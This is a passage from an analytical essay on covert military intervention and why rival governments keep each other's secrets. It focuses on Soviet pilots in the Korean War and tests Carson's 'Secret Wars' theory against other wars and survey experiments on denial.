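The two sides' figures for aircraft losses differ more widely. The Soviet fighters belonged to the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps, whose commander reported at the end of the war that they had shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft and lost 319 aircraft and 110 pilots (Wilson Center, *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps of the Soviet Air Forces*, 1953). The US Air Force acknowledged only 139 losses in air-to-air combat, including 18 bombers. Chinese pilots, who claimed 85 kills, must have shot down some of those.

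The Soviet claims are certainly too high. The corps claimed 65 B-29 heavy bombers, while Korean War Educator counts 16 shot down by enemy fighters. Part of the gap may come from bombers that returned damaged and never flew again, which a Soviet pilot would have counted as kills and the Americans might not. That can't explain Lobov's claim of 12 B-29s after an October 1951 raid by a formation of eight. American claims also need to be treated with caution. US fighter pilots claimed 792 MiGs, far more than the Soviet corps lost, but Chinese and North Korean pilots also flew MiGs.

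Even if the lowest of these numbers is right, Soviet and American airmen killed each other regularly for more than two years. Either government could have used the fighting to stir up public anger.

### What Washington knew

By January 1951, American radio operators had noticed a Soviet-run network of ground stations in North Korea and in Manchuria, the part of China north of the Yalu. On 30 March 1951 the CIA circulated what it considered the first acceptable evidence that Soviet pilots were flying some of the enemy fighters. The US Air Force Security Service, which intercepted enemy communications, had overheard pilots and ground controllers talking in excellent Russian, with an urgency that did not sound like training. In the same report, the analysts judged that Moscow would probably limit itself to protecting Chinese and North Korean supply lines.

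By June 1952 analysts had identified at least nine Soviet fighter units in Manchuria, probably regiments. In July the CIA (1952) reported that, according to an analysis of radio traffic from March to May, Soviet pilots had flown about three-quarters of the MiG-15s that fought and Chinese pilots only 10 percent. The Chinese had mostly flown as a show of force. One of the Americans who listened in, quoted in RallyPoint's *Korean War*, recalled that "we were fighting our own little war with the Soviets."

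Later that month, American intelligence agencies used similar words in a top-secret estimate, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*. They cited signs that Soviet pilots were so heavily involved that the UN and the Soviet Union were already fighting "a de facto air war" over North Korea. Winter-Levy dates memos with this phrase to late 1951 and early 1952, so it may have been in use for some months. According to Lineer, analysts in August 1951 still wrote that a "de facto local war" with the Soviet Union might happen if the communist armies faced decisive defeat.

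The July 1952 estimate is also the best contemporary evidence of how American officials understood the limits. The analysts thought Moscow almost certainly believed it could send more air power to North Korea and Manchuria "under methods presently employed" without serious risk of a bigger war. They doubted that Moscow believed it could send Soviet-manned aircraft over UN-held territory without a grave risk of global war. "Methods presently employed" might refer to the secrecy, the flight limits or both. Either way, the analysts believed the danger depended on how and where Soviet pilots fought, as well as on whether they fought. The estimate also suggests a drawback to silence, since a rival that expects no serious consequences can send more pilots.

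### Who kept the secret

It is harder to establish when anyone in Washington decided to stay quiet. Lineer concludes that President Harry Truman's administration chose active concealment, and that the State Department drew up the policy and coordinated it with other departments. But the record Lineer cites comes from a meeting in November 1953, ten months after Truman left office. Lineer also reconstructs three options that Truman's advisers might have considered, which were to tell the public, do nothing or conceal the pilots, but no document shows that they discussed the choice in those terms.

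The Truman administration's conduct is better evidence, because it changed. In September 1950, before the MiGs arrived, a UN destroyer recovered the body of a bomber crewman after a clash with Soviet aircraft. The State Department announced in a press release that the man was a Soviet lieutenant, and gave his name and serial number. The next month two American jets attacked a Soviet airfield by mistake, and Washington reported to the UN that it had relieved the responsible commander. Neither disclosure led to a wider war. In November 1952, by contrast, MiGs from a base in the Soviet Union, near Vladivostok, fought US Navy fighters from the carrier *Oriskany*, and the Americans shot down at least one. Lineer found no public disclosure of the clash. The Navy gave medals to three of its pilots.

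By then officials were also making public statements that obscured the Soviet role. According to the Washington Times, in 1951, after a year in which the enemy had shot down hundreds of American planes, the Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, announced that communist China had become one of the world's major air powers. This was accurate if measured by the number of aircraft China owned, but it gave the impression that Chinese pilots were winning the battles that Soviet pilots fought.

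In January 1953, in the last weeks of Truman's presidency, the Psychological Strategy Board, which coordinated American propaganda, asked to add Russian broadcasts and leaflets to a campaign that encouraged enemy troops to defect. According to Lineer, officials refused because people could infer from the use of Russian that Americans were fighting Soviet forces. This refusal is the clearest contemporary sign of deliberate concealment. But in April the UN commander offered a reward to any pilot who defected with a modern combat aircraft, and Cutler (1953), in *Memorandum in re Surrendered MIG*, recorded that the leaflets were in Chinese, Korean and Russian. Officials had evidently come to see the risk as acceptable.

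The number of witnesses to Soviet involvement was growing when Dwight Eisenhower succeeded Truman in January 1953. American prisoners who came home that spring described Soviet airmen. One had lived a few hundred yards from an airfield and watched them take off every day. The government classified the prisoners' accounts. At a meeting in November 1953, after the armistice, officials restated the policy that there should be "no unfavorable publicity concerning Soviet participation".

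US officials were willing to criticize Moscow publicly on other matters. That autumn Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the UN, accused Soviet officers of running North Korean camps in which thousands of prisoners had died. The General Assembly passed a resolution of grave concern by 42 votes to 5. Lodge did not mention the Soviet pilots and gunners, which was a much larger matter. Lineer quotes one planning paper in which officials were holding back the fact that Soviet troops had taken part "for rebuttal purposes". By then, at least some of them saw the secret as something they could use in an argument.

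### What they said about their reasons

In *Facing Off and Saving Face*, Carson treated the mutual silence as tacit collusion to prevent escalation. The documents in Lineer's thesis show that American officials wanted to avoid publicity, but show much less clearly what they thought publicity would do. Officials refused the Russian leaflets because of what people might infer from them, but Lineer does not report what officials feared would follow. Lineer fills this gap by arguing that an angry public would probably have forced the president to seek a declaration of war on the Soviet Union, and compares this to the mood that took the United States into war with Spain in 1898.

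The most direct statement of the hawks explanation came later, from Paul Nitze. Korean War Educator quotes him as saying that if the government had started to disclose the facts, the public "would demand retaliation", and that officials did not want a war with the Soviet Union. Nitze was in a position to know, because he directed the State Department's Policy Planning Staff from 1950 to 1953. He had also led the work on NSC-68, a 1950 paper that called for a much bigger military effort against the Soviet Union, and he describes that work in detail in *Paul H. Nitze Oral History Interviews, August 5 and August 6, 1975* (McKinzie, 1990). His testimony is somewhat more credible because news of Soviet pilots killing Americans would have helped win support for that effort, so silence went against a cause he cared about. But he was recalling the events later, and as an official he had good reason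 to remember the silence as prudent.

Weathersby reaches the same conclusion, and told American RadioWorks that Truman went along with the fiction that the pilots were Chinese to avoid a domestic outcry for war. This is a historian's judgement rather than the account of a second witness. In a memo of April 1954, also quoted by Korean War Educator, Truman boasted that "in Korea, we whipped the Russian air force." The memo confirms that he knew about the Soviet pilots, but it doesn't explain why the public was unaware of them.

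There is therefore strong contemporary evidence that Washington knew about the Soviet pilots and hid their involvement, and good evidence that it feared a wider war. The claim that it hid their involvement because of what the American public might demand depends much more on Nitze's account.

### An army too large to hide, and a public that wanted to hit back

American opinion in 1951 gives that claim some independent support. Crane reports in *Killing Vultures, Containing Communism, and Venting Pressure* that in April a third of the public favoured a general war with communist China. A majority wanted air attacks on Manchuria, not knowing that Soviet pilots were based there.

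The CIA's report on the pilots also came at an awkward time. A week later, Truman ordered nuclear weapons and heavy bombers to Okinawa in response to signs of a Chinese offensive and a Soviet build-up. He then dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, which caused an outcry at home. On 12 April MiGs from a Soviet division shot down three B-29s and damaged seven. At Senate hearings on the dismissal, which began in May, members asked why Manchuria was off limits and why the MiG-15 was so good. The presence of Soviet pilots would have helped to answer both questions. By letting the public believe that the pilots were Chinese, the administration gave up a useful argument against bombing Manchuria.

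The polls can't settle the matter, because the public didn't know that bombing Chinese airfields meant killing Russians. Some supporters of the bombing might have reconsidered if they had known, while others might have wanted revenge. The figures also concern only China, and even there two-thirds of the public did not favour general war. The secret leaked at least once. According to Korean War Educator, an American reporter confirmed the Soviet presence in 1951, and a general admitted it. The report did not start an irresistible clamour, which suggests that news of the pilots was not bound to cause one. But a press report that both governments denied carried much less weight than a presidential statement would have, so hawks could do less with it.

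Public opinion also changed while the policy stayed in place. In October 1952 Eisenhower, then a candidate, promised to go to Korea, and Lineer writes that voters took this as a pledge to end the war. Fear that the public would demand escalation explains the silence of 1951 better than the silence of 1953.

China's intervention on the ground was public. Mao called the Chinese soldiers volunteers, but there were far too many of them to hide. After MacArthur's dismissal, Time's *war gloom again* reported that there were 700,000 communist troops in Korea. American intelligence estimated that the communist armies included 277,000 Chinese troops in July 1951 and 680,000 a year later. Mao doesn't seem to have relied on the volunteer label to protect China. In a telegram of October 1950, which Lineer quotes, he told Stalin that China must be prepared for the United States to declare war even though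 Chinese troops would fight as a "Volunteer Army".

Washington made no attempt to keep China's intervention secret. In February 1951 the UN General Assembly voted 44 to 7 that China had engaged in aggression. In the polls two months later, many Americans wanted a bigger war, as Carson's theory would predict when a government has publicised an intervention. Yet Truman resisted this pressure. He refused to bomb Manchuria, dismissed the general who blamed such limits for communist success, and kept the war confined to Korea.

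The hawks might have been harder to resist if the enemy had been the Soviet Union, and giving way to them would have been much worse. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949. Lineer reports that in August 1951 the CIA estimated Moscow could put 13 to 15 divisions into Korea within 30 to 60 days, enough to force the UN to withdraw. Even a modest chance of giving way could have justified silence about the pilots, though China's case suggests the chance was smaller than Nitze implied.

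### Other explanations

Protecting signals intelligence was probably a motive for Washington's secrecy throughout. Much of what it knew came from the radio network that guided Soviet fighters, and a public announcement might have led Moscow to change its procedures. American pilots could also hear Russian on their own radios, and returning prisoners had seen Soviet airmen. The government could have published what the prisoners saw without exposing any intercepts, but it classified their accounts.

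Lack of proof, rather than collusion, could explain why Truman made no formal accusation. In September 1950 the Americans had a body with identity papers and made the incident public. From 1951 they had no prisoner, and Lineer thinks a Soviet denial could have damaged American credibility. But lack of proof doesn't explain why officials turned down the Russian leaflets. A government that believes an accusation but can't prove it should be happy for people to work it out for themselves.

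Concern for allies may also have mattered. In May 1953 Eisenhower's National Security Council discussed plans to extend the war beyond Korea. Eisenhower told the council that many Europeans thought global war would obliterate their civilisation and be worse than surrendering to communism, and that the United States could not risk losing its allies. News of a Soviet-American air war would surely have alarmed the same people. But the discussion was about widening the war, and Lineer cites no official who gave the allies as a reason for hiding the pilots. This motive is also hard to separate from Carson's, because the allies feared escalation.

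The arrangement had military advantages too. As long as Soviet pilots stayed in the north, they did not attack UN troops or airfields, and the Americans kept control of the air over the front. If the pilots' role had been exposed, Moscow might have felt free to drop these limits. The United States was also not ready for a larger war. Vandenberg told the Senate that it was running "a shoestring air force" for a country with global responsibilities. Shulsky's point about weakness applies here as well. The available response was to bomb the airfields the Soviet pilots used, but Washington held back because that could have brought the Soviet Union fully into the war. Truman would therefore have looked weak if the public had learned that Soviet pilots were killing Americans.

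Fear of antiwar opinion does not explain the secrecy of the early period well. The public already wanted to bomb the enemy's bases, so a government worried about opposition to the war had little reason to hide the enemy's provocation.

Fear of escalation is weakest as an explanation for Washington's silence after the war. If Washington kept quiet only because talking could start a wider war, it should have become freer to speak after the armistice of July 1953. Ellis Briggs, the US ambassador to South Korea, was among those who later called for exposing the Soviet role, but Lineer writes that the idea had little appeal once political passions had cooled. Officials may also have worried that the truce would fail, or have been unwilling to admit that two administrations had misled the public about who was killing American airmen. The CIA's report of 30 March 1951 carries a release date of March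 2010.

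## Other wars, and when rivals expose each other

Carson first published the argument in an article about the Korean War, so the other wars in *Secret Wars* are a better test of it than Korea. The book's case chapters cover Spain (1936–1939), Korea, Vietnam (1964–1968) and Afghanistan (1979–1986), and several powers intervened in each war. In the roundtable that Goddard chaired, Schuessler reports that 12 of 16 interventions fit the theory in both outcome and process.

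### How much twelve out of sixteen proves

Carson chose local wars that were already under way, had some major-power involvement and had not escalated to a large scale. The theory predicts that a power will intervene covertly when the risk of escalation is severe. According to Weeks, Carson judges the risk partly by whether the intervention could lead great powers to fight each other or would spread the war to new territory. A rival that detects the intervention is more likely to stay silent if nobody else is exposing it.

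The theory gets the outcome right if the government did what it predicts, and the process right if, as far as the records show, the government acted for the predicted reasons. Preble (2019), in *Covert Wars, To What End?*, a review of Carson's book and another on covert regime change, quotes an example from Korea. John Davies of the State Department wrote that Soviet leaders must realise they were "playing with the volatile fire of American democracy". Davies was thinking about hawks, and expected Moscow to be thinking about them too.

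If the theory predicted outcomes no better than a coin toss, it would get 12 or more of the 16 right about 4 percent of the time. But the interventions are not independent tests, because powers in the same war react to each other. And if 12 of the 16 were covert, a rule that always predicted secrecy would also get 12 right, without explaining any of them. The process standard is therefore more demanding. It also leaves more to judgement, and Carson both built the theory and judged the records, although Schuessler praises him for admitting where the book's evidence is mixed or weak.

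The score is evidence about why governments chose secrecy. Carson studied only wars that had stayed small, so we can't use it to judge whether secrecy kept them small. To find out, we would need to compare them with similar wars in which somebody exposed the hidden intervention, and see which grew.

Interventions that were dangerous but open, such as China's entry into the Korean War, are the hardest for the theory to explain. Reiter makes a similar point about American ground forces in South Vietnam, which had to be massive to have a chance of winning. Carson agreed that some missions are too big to hide, but replied that a government can still decline to acknowledge a force everyone can see. He is right, but this makes the theory harder to refute, since an intervention can count as restrained whether or not anyone hid it.

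### Spain: hawks in other people's countries

In July 1936 army officers rebelled against the Spanish Republic. The following month 27 European countries, including Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union, agreed not to intervene. Germany and Italy armed the rebels anyway, and the Soviet Union armed the Republic. Stalin did not approve military aid until mid-September, according to Kowalsky (2014), although Moscow was already using the war heavily in propaganda at home.

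Winter-Levy reports that Carson found German records in which officials tracked the covert Soviet role and adjusted Germany's own to avoid strengthening hawks in France and Britain. If German involvement had become too large or too visible, those hawks could have argued for openly backing the Spanish Republic, and Germany might have faced a war with two major powers over a country that mattered only moderately to it. Publicity about Soviet arms posed some of the same danger for Germany because it would have drawn attention to foreign intervention in general.

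The hawks in this case were outside both rival countries. Hitler did not have to worry much about voters, and Stalin worried even less. The theory therefore applies even when neither rival is a democracy, as long as a nearby democracy might join the war.

Spain is stronger evidence that governments hid their own interventions than that they kept quiet about their rivals'. Carson counts Nazi Germany among the governments that colluded after detecting a covert intervention. But Germany had broken the same agreement, so it had an obvious reason not to demand an inquiry into who else was breaking it. Nazi propaganda was also heavily anti-communist, which makes any restraint about Soviet arms more striking but harder to measure. The German records are valuable because they show that officials considered foreign hawks when deciding how much to send.

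### Laos and Vietnam: one president, two policies

President Lyndon Johnson fought openly in Vietnam and covertly in neighboring Laos. A 1962 international agreement had made Laos neutral, but North Vietnam moved troops and supplies through it to South Vietnam, and the United States attacked them there. Neither government acknowledged its operations in Laos. If either had, the other would have had a public reason to extend the war to a second country, and China, which borders Laos, might have felt obliged to respond.

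This is the most useful comparison in the book because Johnson answered to the same public and faced the same enemy in both places. He was open where the fighting stayed within the recognised battlefield and secretive where it spread beyond, as Carson's criteria for escalation risk predict. A difference between democracies and dictatorships can't explain this, because the same democracy did both.

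Fear of doves could also explain the secrecy about Laos, though, because an administration that had trouble defending one war would hardly have wanted to announce another in a neutral country. To separate the two motives, historians need papers in which officials say whom they were hiding the war in Laos from.

The communist powers also had hidden roles. Soviet personnel trained North Vietnamese crews to fire anti-aircraft missiles, and some may have fired the missiles themselves or flown combat missions. Carson reports that American leaders colluded in keeping such interventions quiet, as Truman's administration had in Korea. Disclosure again risked escalation, since Johnson could not easily have announced that Soviet crews were shooting down American pilots and then done nothing.

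Reiter points out that half a century later there is still no official account of what the Soviet Union did in Vietnam, and no reliable estimate of how many Soviet troops served or died there. American files are therefore a poor guide to how large a provocation Washington was keeping quiet about. A foreign air defence force is much harder to ignore than a few advisers. Smaller roles are even easier to miss, such as the token force that Reiter says Norway secretly sent to the war.

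### Afghanistan: protecting the go-between

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States armed Afghan rebels through neighbouring Pakistan. Preble writes that in the early 1980s officials in Washington kept their modest aid secret because they feared that exposing Pakistan's role might provoke a Soviet attack on that country. The need for secrecy limited the kind of aid they could give, since large shipments of modern American weapons would have been hard to deny.

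In March 1985 President Ronald Reagan signed a directive that authorised more sophisticated weapons. The aim changed from harassing Soviet forces to driving them out. By then the programme was an open secret, but the administration still concealed parts of it to keep the war from escalating. The theory can explain the change if officials had come to see a Soviet attack on Pakistan as less likely. This explanation would need evidence that they thought so before 1985, because otherwise any bolder policy could be taken as a sign that the risk had fallen.

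American hawks mattered little here because, as Weeks noted, the public was weary of war. Washington feared instead that Soviet leaders might feel they had to punish Pakistan if its role became undeniable. Afghanistan therefore supports the claim that interveners hide their role to spare a rival from having to respond, but it offers much less support for the more surprising claim that the rival helps them hide it.

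The hidden aid also sent Moscow a message, but its meaning isn't obvious. In an article on Angola and Afghanistan, Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued that covert aid can show an adversary that a state is determined, because the state spends money it can't get back and accepts some risk of retaliation abroad and trouble at home. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, replied that open intervention usually involves more of all three, so a rival could just as well read covert aid as a sign of weakness.

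Carson and Yarhi-Milo answered that a rival will compare covert aid with doing nothing if it knows that open intervention is out of the question. O'Rourke asked how costly open intervention must be before it counts as out of the question. It seems fairly clear that it was in Afghanistan, since sending American troops to fight the Soviet army could have started a world war. It is much less clear in places such as Guatemala or Chile, which the United States could have invaded but chose not to.

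### Iraq: the silence that ended

After the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, Iran secretly supplied weapons to Shiite militias that attacked American troops. The weapons included roadside bombs that could pierce armoured vehicles. According to Preble, President George W. Bush's administration at first concealed Iran's role, then made it public in 2007. Preble says Iran bore some responsibility for hundreds, if not thousands, of American deaths.

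Preble thinks the aftermath counts against Carson's theory. The disclosure was an attempt to shift public sentiment, and it failed. There was no groundswell of support for escalation, let alone for a war with Iran. Preble argues that if ordinary Americans were as hawkish as the theory supposes, news that Iran had helped to kill so many soldiers should have made them more eager to fight.

That is a strong objection to the idea that exposure reliably angers the public, but a weaker one to the theory's account of what leaders do, because leaders act on what they expect. If Bush's officials feared public anger in the early years and feared it less by 2007, when the war in Iraq had become very unpopular, the theory would predict that they would keep quiet at first and speak out later. But if they never expected much of a reaction, they must have had some other reason to keep quiet at first. They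 may have had too little proof, or been reluctant to admit that the occupation was going badly.

The administration also had a credibility problem. It had gone to war on faulty intelligence about Iraqi weapons, so many people would have doubted new intelligence about Iranian ones. A government whose word the public distrusts gains less by exposing a rival, and probably also provokes less anger.

### When silence stops being worth it

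Under the earlier inequality, state B should keep state A's secret if the extra danger from publicity outweighs what B gives up by staying silent. B's calculation can change in several ways.

Publicity may stop being dangerous if hawks have lost influence, as they perhaps had by 2007, or if the rival is too weak to turn a quarrel into a large war. Iran could hurt American troops in Iraq, but a war with Iran would not have been a war between great powers.

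B may also have more to gain from blaming A. In February 1951 the United States wanted the United Nations to condemn China, and could not have won the vote while treating China's army as a secret. The gain is largest when B needs allies to share a burden, or needs to explain to its own public why a war is going badly. A rising death toll also gives B more reason to blame A, because A can do more harm each month that B stays silent.

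Third parties also expose secrets that rivals would keep for each other. Winter-Levy thinks Carson gives this too little attention, since commercial satellite images, smartphones and amateur investigators have made covert acts much easier to expose. After Russian agents poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, the research group Bellingcat apparently identified them. British officials reportedly learned of several of the group's findings shortly before the public did. A government in that position can't keep the secret for long, and may look complicit if it tries.

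Secrets often leaked even before smartphones. Preble reports O'Rourke's finding that most covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War failed to stay covert. In the earlier example, B did better to speak up once the chance of a leak passed about 46 percent, so a leak rate above half would be enough to end its silence. But the leak has to come while the conflict is still dangerous, because one that comes 20 years later does B little harm.

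These changes can add up. In the original example, publicity raised the chance of a large war by 8 percentage points, and B gained 2 by exposing A. Suppose the chance of a leak is 10 percent. If the added danger falls to 6 points, the gain rises to 3 and the chance of a leak rises to 30 percent, B should expose A. Any one or two of these changes would not be enough. A historian who asks what ended a silence may therefore find several causes, none of which was enough alone.

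B also has options between silence and a public accusation. Sukin and Hedgecock note that states sometimes accuse an attacker privately to keep a confrontation under control. B can privately tell A that it knows about the mines, and perhaps retaliate in secret. This reduces the harm B suffers by staying silent in public, so the silence should last longer.

### What the record leaves out

Historians can find a well-kept shared secret only if somebody eventually reveals it. Arbitter writes that the secret of the Korean air war came out in the early 1990s, when former Soviet pilots gave interviews and researchers got into Soviet archives. That required the collapse of the Soviet Union. If the Soviet state had survived and kept its archives closed, the evidence for the best-documented case of collusion might still be limited to rumours and a few American files.

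This bias could hide evidence for Carson's theory, because the most successful collusion is the least likely to appear in any archive. But the theory also assumes that other major powers almost always detect covert interventions, and the bias weakens Carson's argument for this. The evidence comes from interventions that researchers know about, which are unlikely to include any that nobody ever detected. If many went unnoticed, some rivals that seem to have kept quiet deliberately did not know there was anything to reveal.

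Standard data can't fill the gap. In the roundtable, Carson warned that two widely used datasets on war, Militarized Interstate Disputes and Correlates of War, are wrong about who fought in some conflicts because they miss covert participants. Reiter and colleagues have started to correct such records, and they include hidden interventions such as the Soviet Union's substantial military aid to China against Japan in the 1930s. Carson advises relying more on archives and less on news reports, and admitting more uncertainty about what each case shows.

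Better records would do less to settle Weeks's worry that some trait, such as dictatorship, makes leaders both take risks and act secretly. Carson replies that opponents and third parties also shape the risk, but this only weakens the link, because leaders still choose some of the risk themselves. Democratic leaders have also intervened covertly, but dictators could still be much more likely to do so. The book has only one standalone case of intervention by a democracy, which is roughly what one would expect if regime type mattered.

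O'Rourke's figures support Carson on this point, but they also raise a problem, because governments evidently choose secrecy even when they have little escalation to fear. O'Rourke counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only 6 open ones, so at least one democracy was very willing to act in secret. But O'Rourke found that fear of a superpower war explains only some of these choices, such as operations against the Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies. In most of the others, Washington acted covertly because the stakes were too low to justify sending troops. In the Western Hemisphere, where a clash with Soviet forces was usually unlikely, Preble reports 18 covert interventions and 3 open ones.

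The comparison between Vietnam and Laos is the best reply to Weeks, who accepts that regime type is less of a problem for comparisons within a single case. Several more comparisons like it would make the reply more persuasive, especially ones in which a government exposed one hidden act by a rival and kept quiet about another at around the same time.

### Do people demand less revenge for a denied attack?

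Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who sees a denial. In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) gave Americans a short fictional news report in which a country attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sank two. Some readers learned that the country had claimed responsibility, and others that it had denied responsibility. Readers then rated four possible responses: public condemnation, sanctions, air strikes, and a declaration of war followed by invasion. Bloch and McManus combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100.

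A slightly earlier experiment, reported by Pischedda and Cheon in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2023), had found no such benefit from denial. The scenario was an explosion at a NATO base. In it, Russia had warned of "unpredictable consequences" if NATO kept arming Ukraine, and experts considered Russia the likely culprit without ruling out an accident.

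| Experiment | Who was responsible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bloch and McManus, 954 people | Iran, according to independent observers | Denial cut demand for escalation by nearly 14 points |
| Bloch and McManus, 477 people | Qatar, according to independent observers | The cut was about 50 percent larger |
| Bloch and McManus, 492 people | Iran, according to witnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and the press | The cut was less than a quarter as large, and fell short of the usual statistical standard |
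| Political Violence at a Glance | Russia, probably | Denial had no apparent effect on demand for escalation |

In the first of these experiments, Iran's denial reduced support for even the most dangerous options, by 22 percent for air strikes and 19 percent for war. Bloch and McManus also asked people how sure they were that Iran was responsible, how much America's reputation would suffer if the United States did nothing, and how insulted they felt. Doubt about who was responsible accounted for an estimated 32 percent of the effect, concern for reputation for 22 percent, and insult for 10 percent. With Qatar as the attacker, doubt accounted for 60 percent.

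The importance of doubt in the Qatar experiment doesn't fit well with Carson's *Secret Wars*, in which governments know who did it and secrecy works by sparing them from having to respond. Most of the measured benefit of denial came from people who were less sure that Qatar had done it, and the benefit nearly disappeared when the evidence was overwhelming. There were signs, too weak to rely on, that the denial would have made people keener to escalate if it hadn't also made them less certain. The results for reputation fit Carson better, because people felt less need to defend America's standing when the attacker had not openly challenged it.

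Both attackers were also much weaker than the United States. Bloch and McManus expect denial to matter less against a stronger country, because people are already reluctant to fight one. The experiment with Russia, the only great-power rival of the three, found no effect on demand for escalation. But people were less willing to give in to Russia's demands when nobody had claimed the attack, so deniability may make an attack less useful as a threat without reducing the risk of escalation.

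Research on proxies also gives mixed results. Williamson (2023), in *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, tested American reactions to attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors and found modest effects. Sukin and Hedgecock found that people blamed the sponsoring state less when a proxy carried out the attack, but were as keen to retaliate by force against the proxy as against the state. Using a proxy may therefore protect the sponsor, but it doesn't make the conflict more peaceful.

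The figures from the experiment with West Point cadets somewhat qualify its finding that deniable attacks made escalation more likely but milder. Sukin and Hedgecock asked 735 cadets about an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight civilians. After a cyberattack, 40.7 percent of cadets chose a response that counted as escalation, compared with 5 percent after an armed attack. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted bombing as escalation when it answered a cyberattack but not when it answered a bombing, so cadets had fewer ways to escalate after an armed attack.

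Sukin and Hedgecock checked for this by working out what cadets would have chosen at random. After a cyberattack by Iran-sponsored insurgents, 43 percent would have escalated by chance and 54 percent did. After an armed attack by the same group, 29 percent would have escalated by chance and only 9 percent did. The difference remains after accounting for chance, but it is smaller than in the headline figures. The finding about severity matters more for Carson. When the Iranian army attacked, 27 percent of cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran. When the insurgents attacked, only 7 percent did, although 71 percent thought the group had strong ties to Iran.

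Nearly all this work varies what the attacker does. Carson's more surprising claim concerns the victim, who decides whether to publish what it knows. *Responding to uncertainty* comes closer to testing this, because it varied what the victim's government knew. The two Iranian experiments by Bloch and McManus also give a rough idea of what publication does. When the only evidence came from unnamed observers, Iran's denial reduced people's demand for escalation by nearly 14 points. When the American government had released satellite images, and witnesses, other governments and reporters supported its account, the denial reduced it by less than 4. The samples were ten months apart and the evidence came from several sources at once, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that an attacker's denial reduces demand for escalation much less once the victim publishes its proof.

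## Why denial can matter when everyone knows

In the experiments by Bloch and McManus, a denial lost most of its effect once readers saw strong public evidence. Yet governments often refuse to admit acts that newspapers have already reported, as the US government did with parts of its aid to Afghan rebels. This is partly because people who know a fact may not know who else knows it, and governments that know it don't have to admit it.

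### Four states of a fact

In the mined harbour example, at first only state A knows who laid the mines. Then state B's navy works it out, so both governments know, but A still thinks its secret is safe. Suppose A's ambassador then watches B's sailors lift a mine with A's markings on it, and the sailors see the ambassador watching. The secret is now common knowledge, meaning that both governments know it, each knows that the other knows, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. A's prime minister may then admit to the mines in a speech, which is acknowledgement.

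| State of the fact | What A's leaders can be held to | What B's leaders can be held to |
|---|---|---|
| Only A knows | Nothing | Nothing, because they don't know whom to blame |
| Both know, but A doesn't realise it | Nothing until B speaks | Their own hawks could blame them for inaction if the secret leaked, but A can't read anything into their silence |
| Common knowledge between the governments | They can't plead surprise if B retaliates | A can treat their silence as a choice, and perhaps as permission |
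| A has acknowledged the mines | Their own words, at the United Nations and at home | A public answer, because they can't claim to doubt what A has admitted |

Common knowledge matters most when people need each other's support to act. Suppose three party leaders in B want air strikes on A. The government would have to give in if all three demanded strikes together, but anyone who spoke up without the other two would look reckless. So each leader will speak only if at least 80 percent sure that both of the others will.

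Suppose the navy briefs each leader alone, and each puts the chance that any one colleague has been briefed at 60 percent (the numbers here are invented). The chance that both have been is then only 36 percent, so nobody speaks. Now suppose a newspaper prints the story and A denies it. All three leaders are sure the denial is false, but each thinks any one colleague is only 85 percent likely to believe the newspaper. The chance that both do is about 72 percent, so the leaders still keep quiet. If A admits to the mines, they no longer have to guess what their colleagues believe, and all three can speak.

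### What work does the fig leaf do?

In the roundtable that Goddard chaired, Reiter asked why "the fig leaf of public denial" is so important when everyone knows what is going on. He compared it to people getting along more easily by ignoring an awkward fact they can all see, and to supporters overlooking a leader's personal scandals as long as the leader denies them. He thinks Carson explains well how denial helps control escalation in war, but that this is one case of a general human habit that still needs explaining.

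Reiter calls such facts common knowledge, but many open secrets aren't common knowledge in the strict sense, because people can't be sure what others believe. That answers part of the challenge, but it doesn't explain why denial should matter between two governments that have no doubts left. There are at least four possible reasons.

**Denial may still signal restraint.** Carson's own answer, as Schuessler summarises it, is that a government shows how committed it is to a limited war by refusing to acknowledge the obvious. Schuessler noticed something similar in his research on American presidents who said they were being pushed into war against their will. He doubts that political insiders fully believed them, and suspects that the insiders helped maintain the fiction that war was a last resort.

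Hidden acts can also be used to threaten. In a 2020 University of Chicago podcast, Carson described American officials who wanted North Vietnam to detect covert harassment so that it would fear something worse. Secrecy kept the incident smaller than an open attack would have been, but the officials were not trying to reassure anyone. Carson also thinks the arrangement can break down if one side takes too much advantage of it. If Soviet pilots in Korea had started attacking American troops behind the front, he suggested, Washington might well have publicised their role.

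**Denial may leave the other side room not to respond.** If A won't admit to laying the mines, B's leaders can tell parliament that the navy is still investigating. An admission would take away that excuse. This reason can apply even when B is certain A did it and A's message is hostile.

**Denial may avoid setting a legal precedent.** International law develops partly from what states do and how they justify it. Winter-Levy cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, who argues that acts a state refuses to admit can't count as evidence of state practice or of how that state interprets its treaties. A government may therefore prefer silence to a justification that its enemies could later use.

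**Denial may spare governments from having to take an official position on an issue.** In the podcast, Carson gives the example of the Obama administration, which struggled to decide whether and when to accuse Russia of interfering in the 2016 election. Accusing a foreign power starts a crisis, and the accuser needs some idea of how to end it. This accusation would also have looked like an attempt to help Hillary Clinton win. Carson cites reports that the administration decided to respond in kind through cyberspace, which would have drawn less attention.

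### Israel's strike on a Syrian reactor

In March 2007 Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, copied about three dozen photographs from the computer of Syria's atomic energy chief while he was visiting Vienna. The photographs showed a secret reactor at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria, that resembled a North Korean reactor that makes plutonium. North Korean workers were at the site. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, urged President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush declined, partly because American intelligence had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor shortly after midnight on 6 September.

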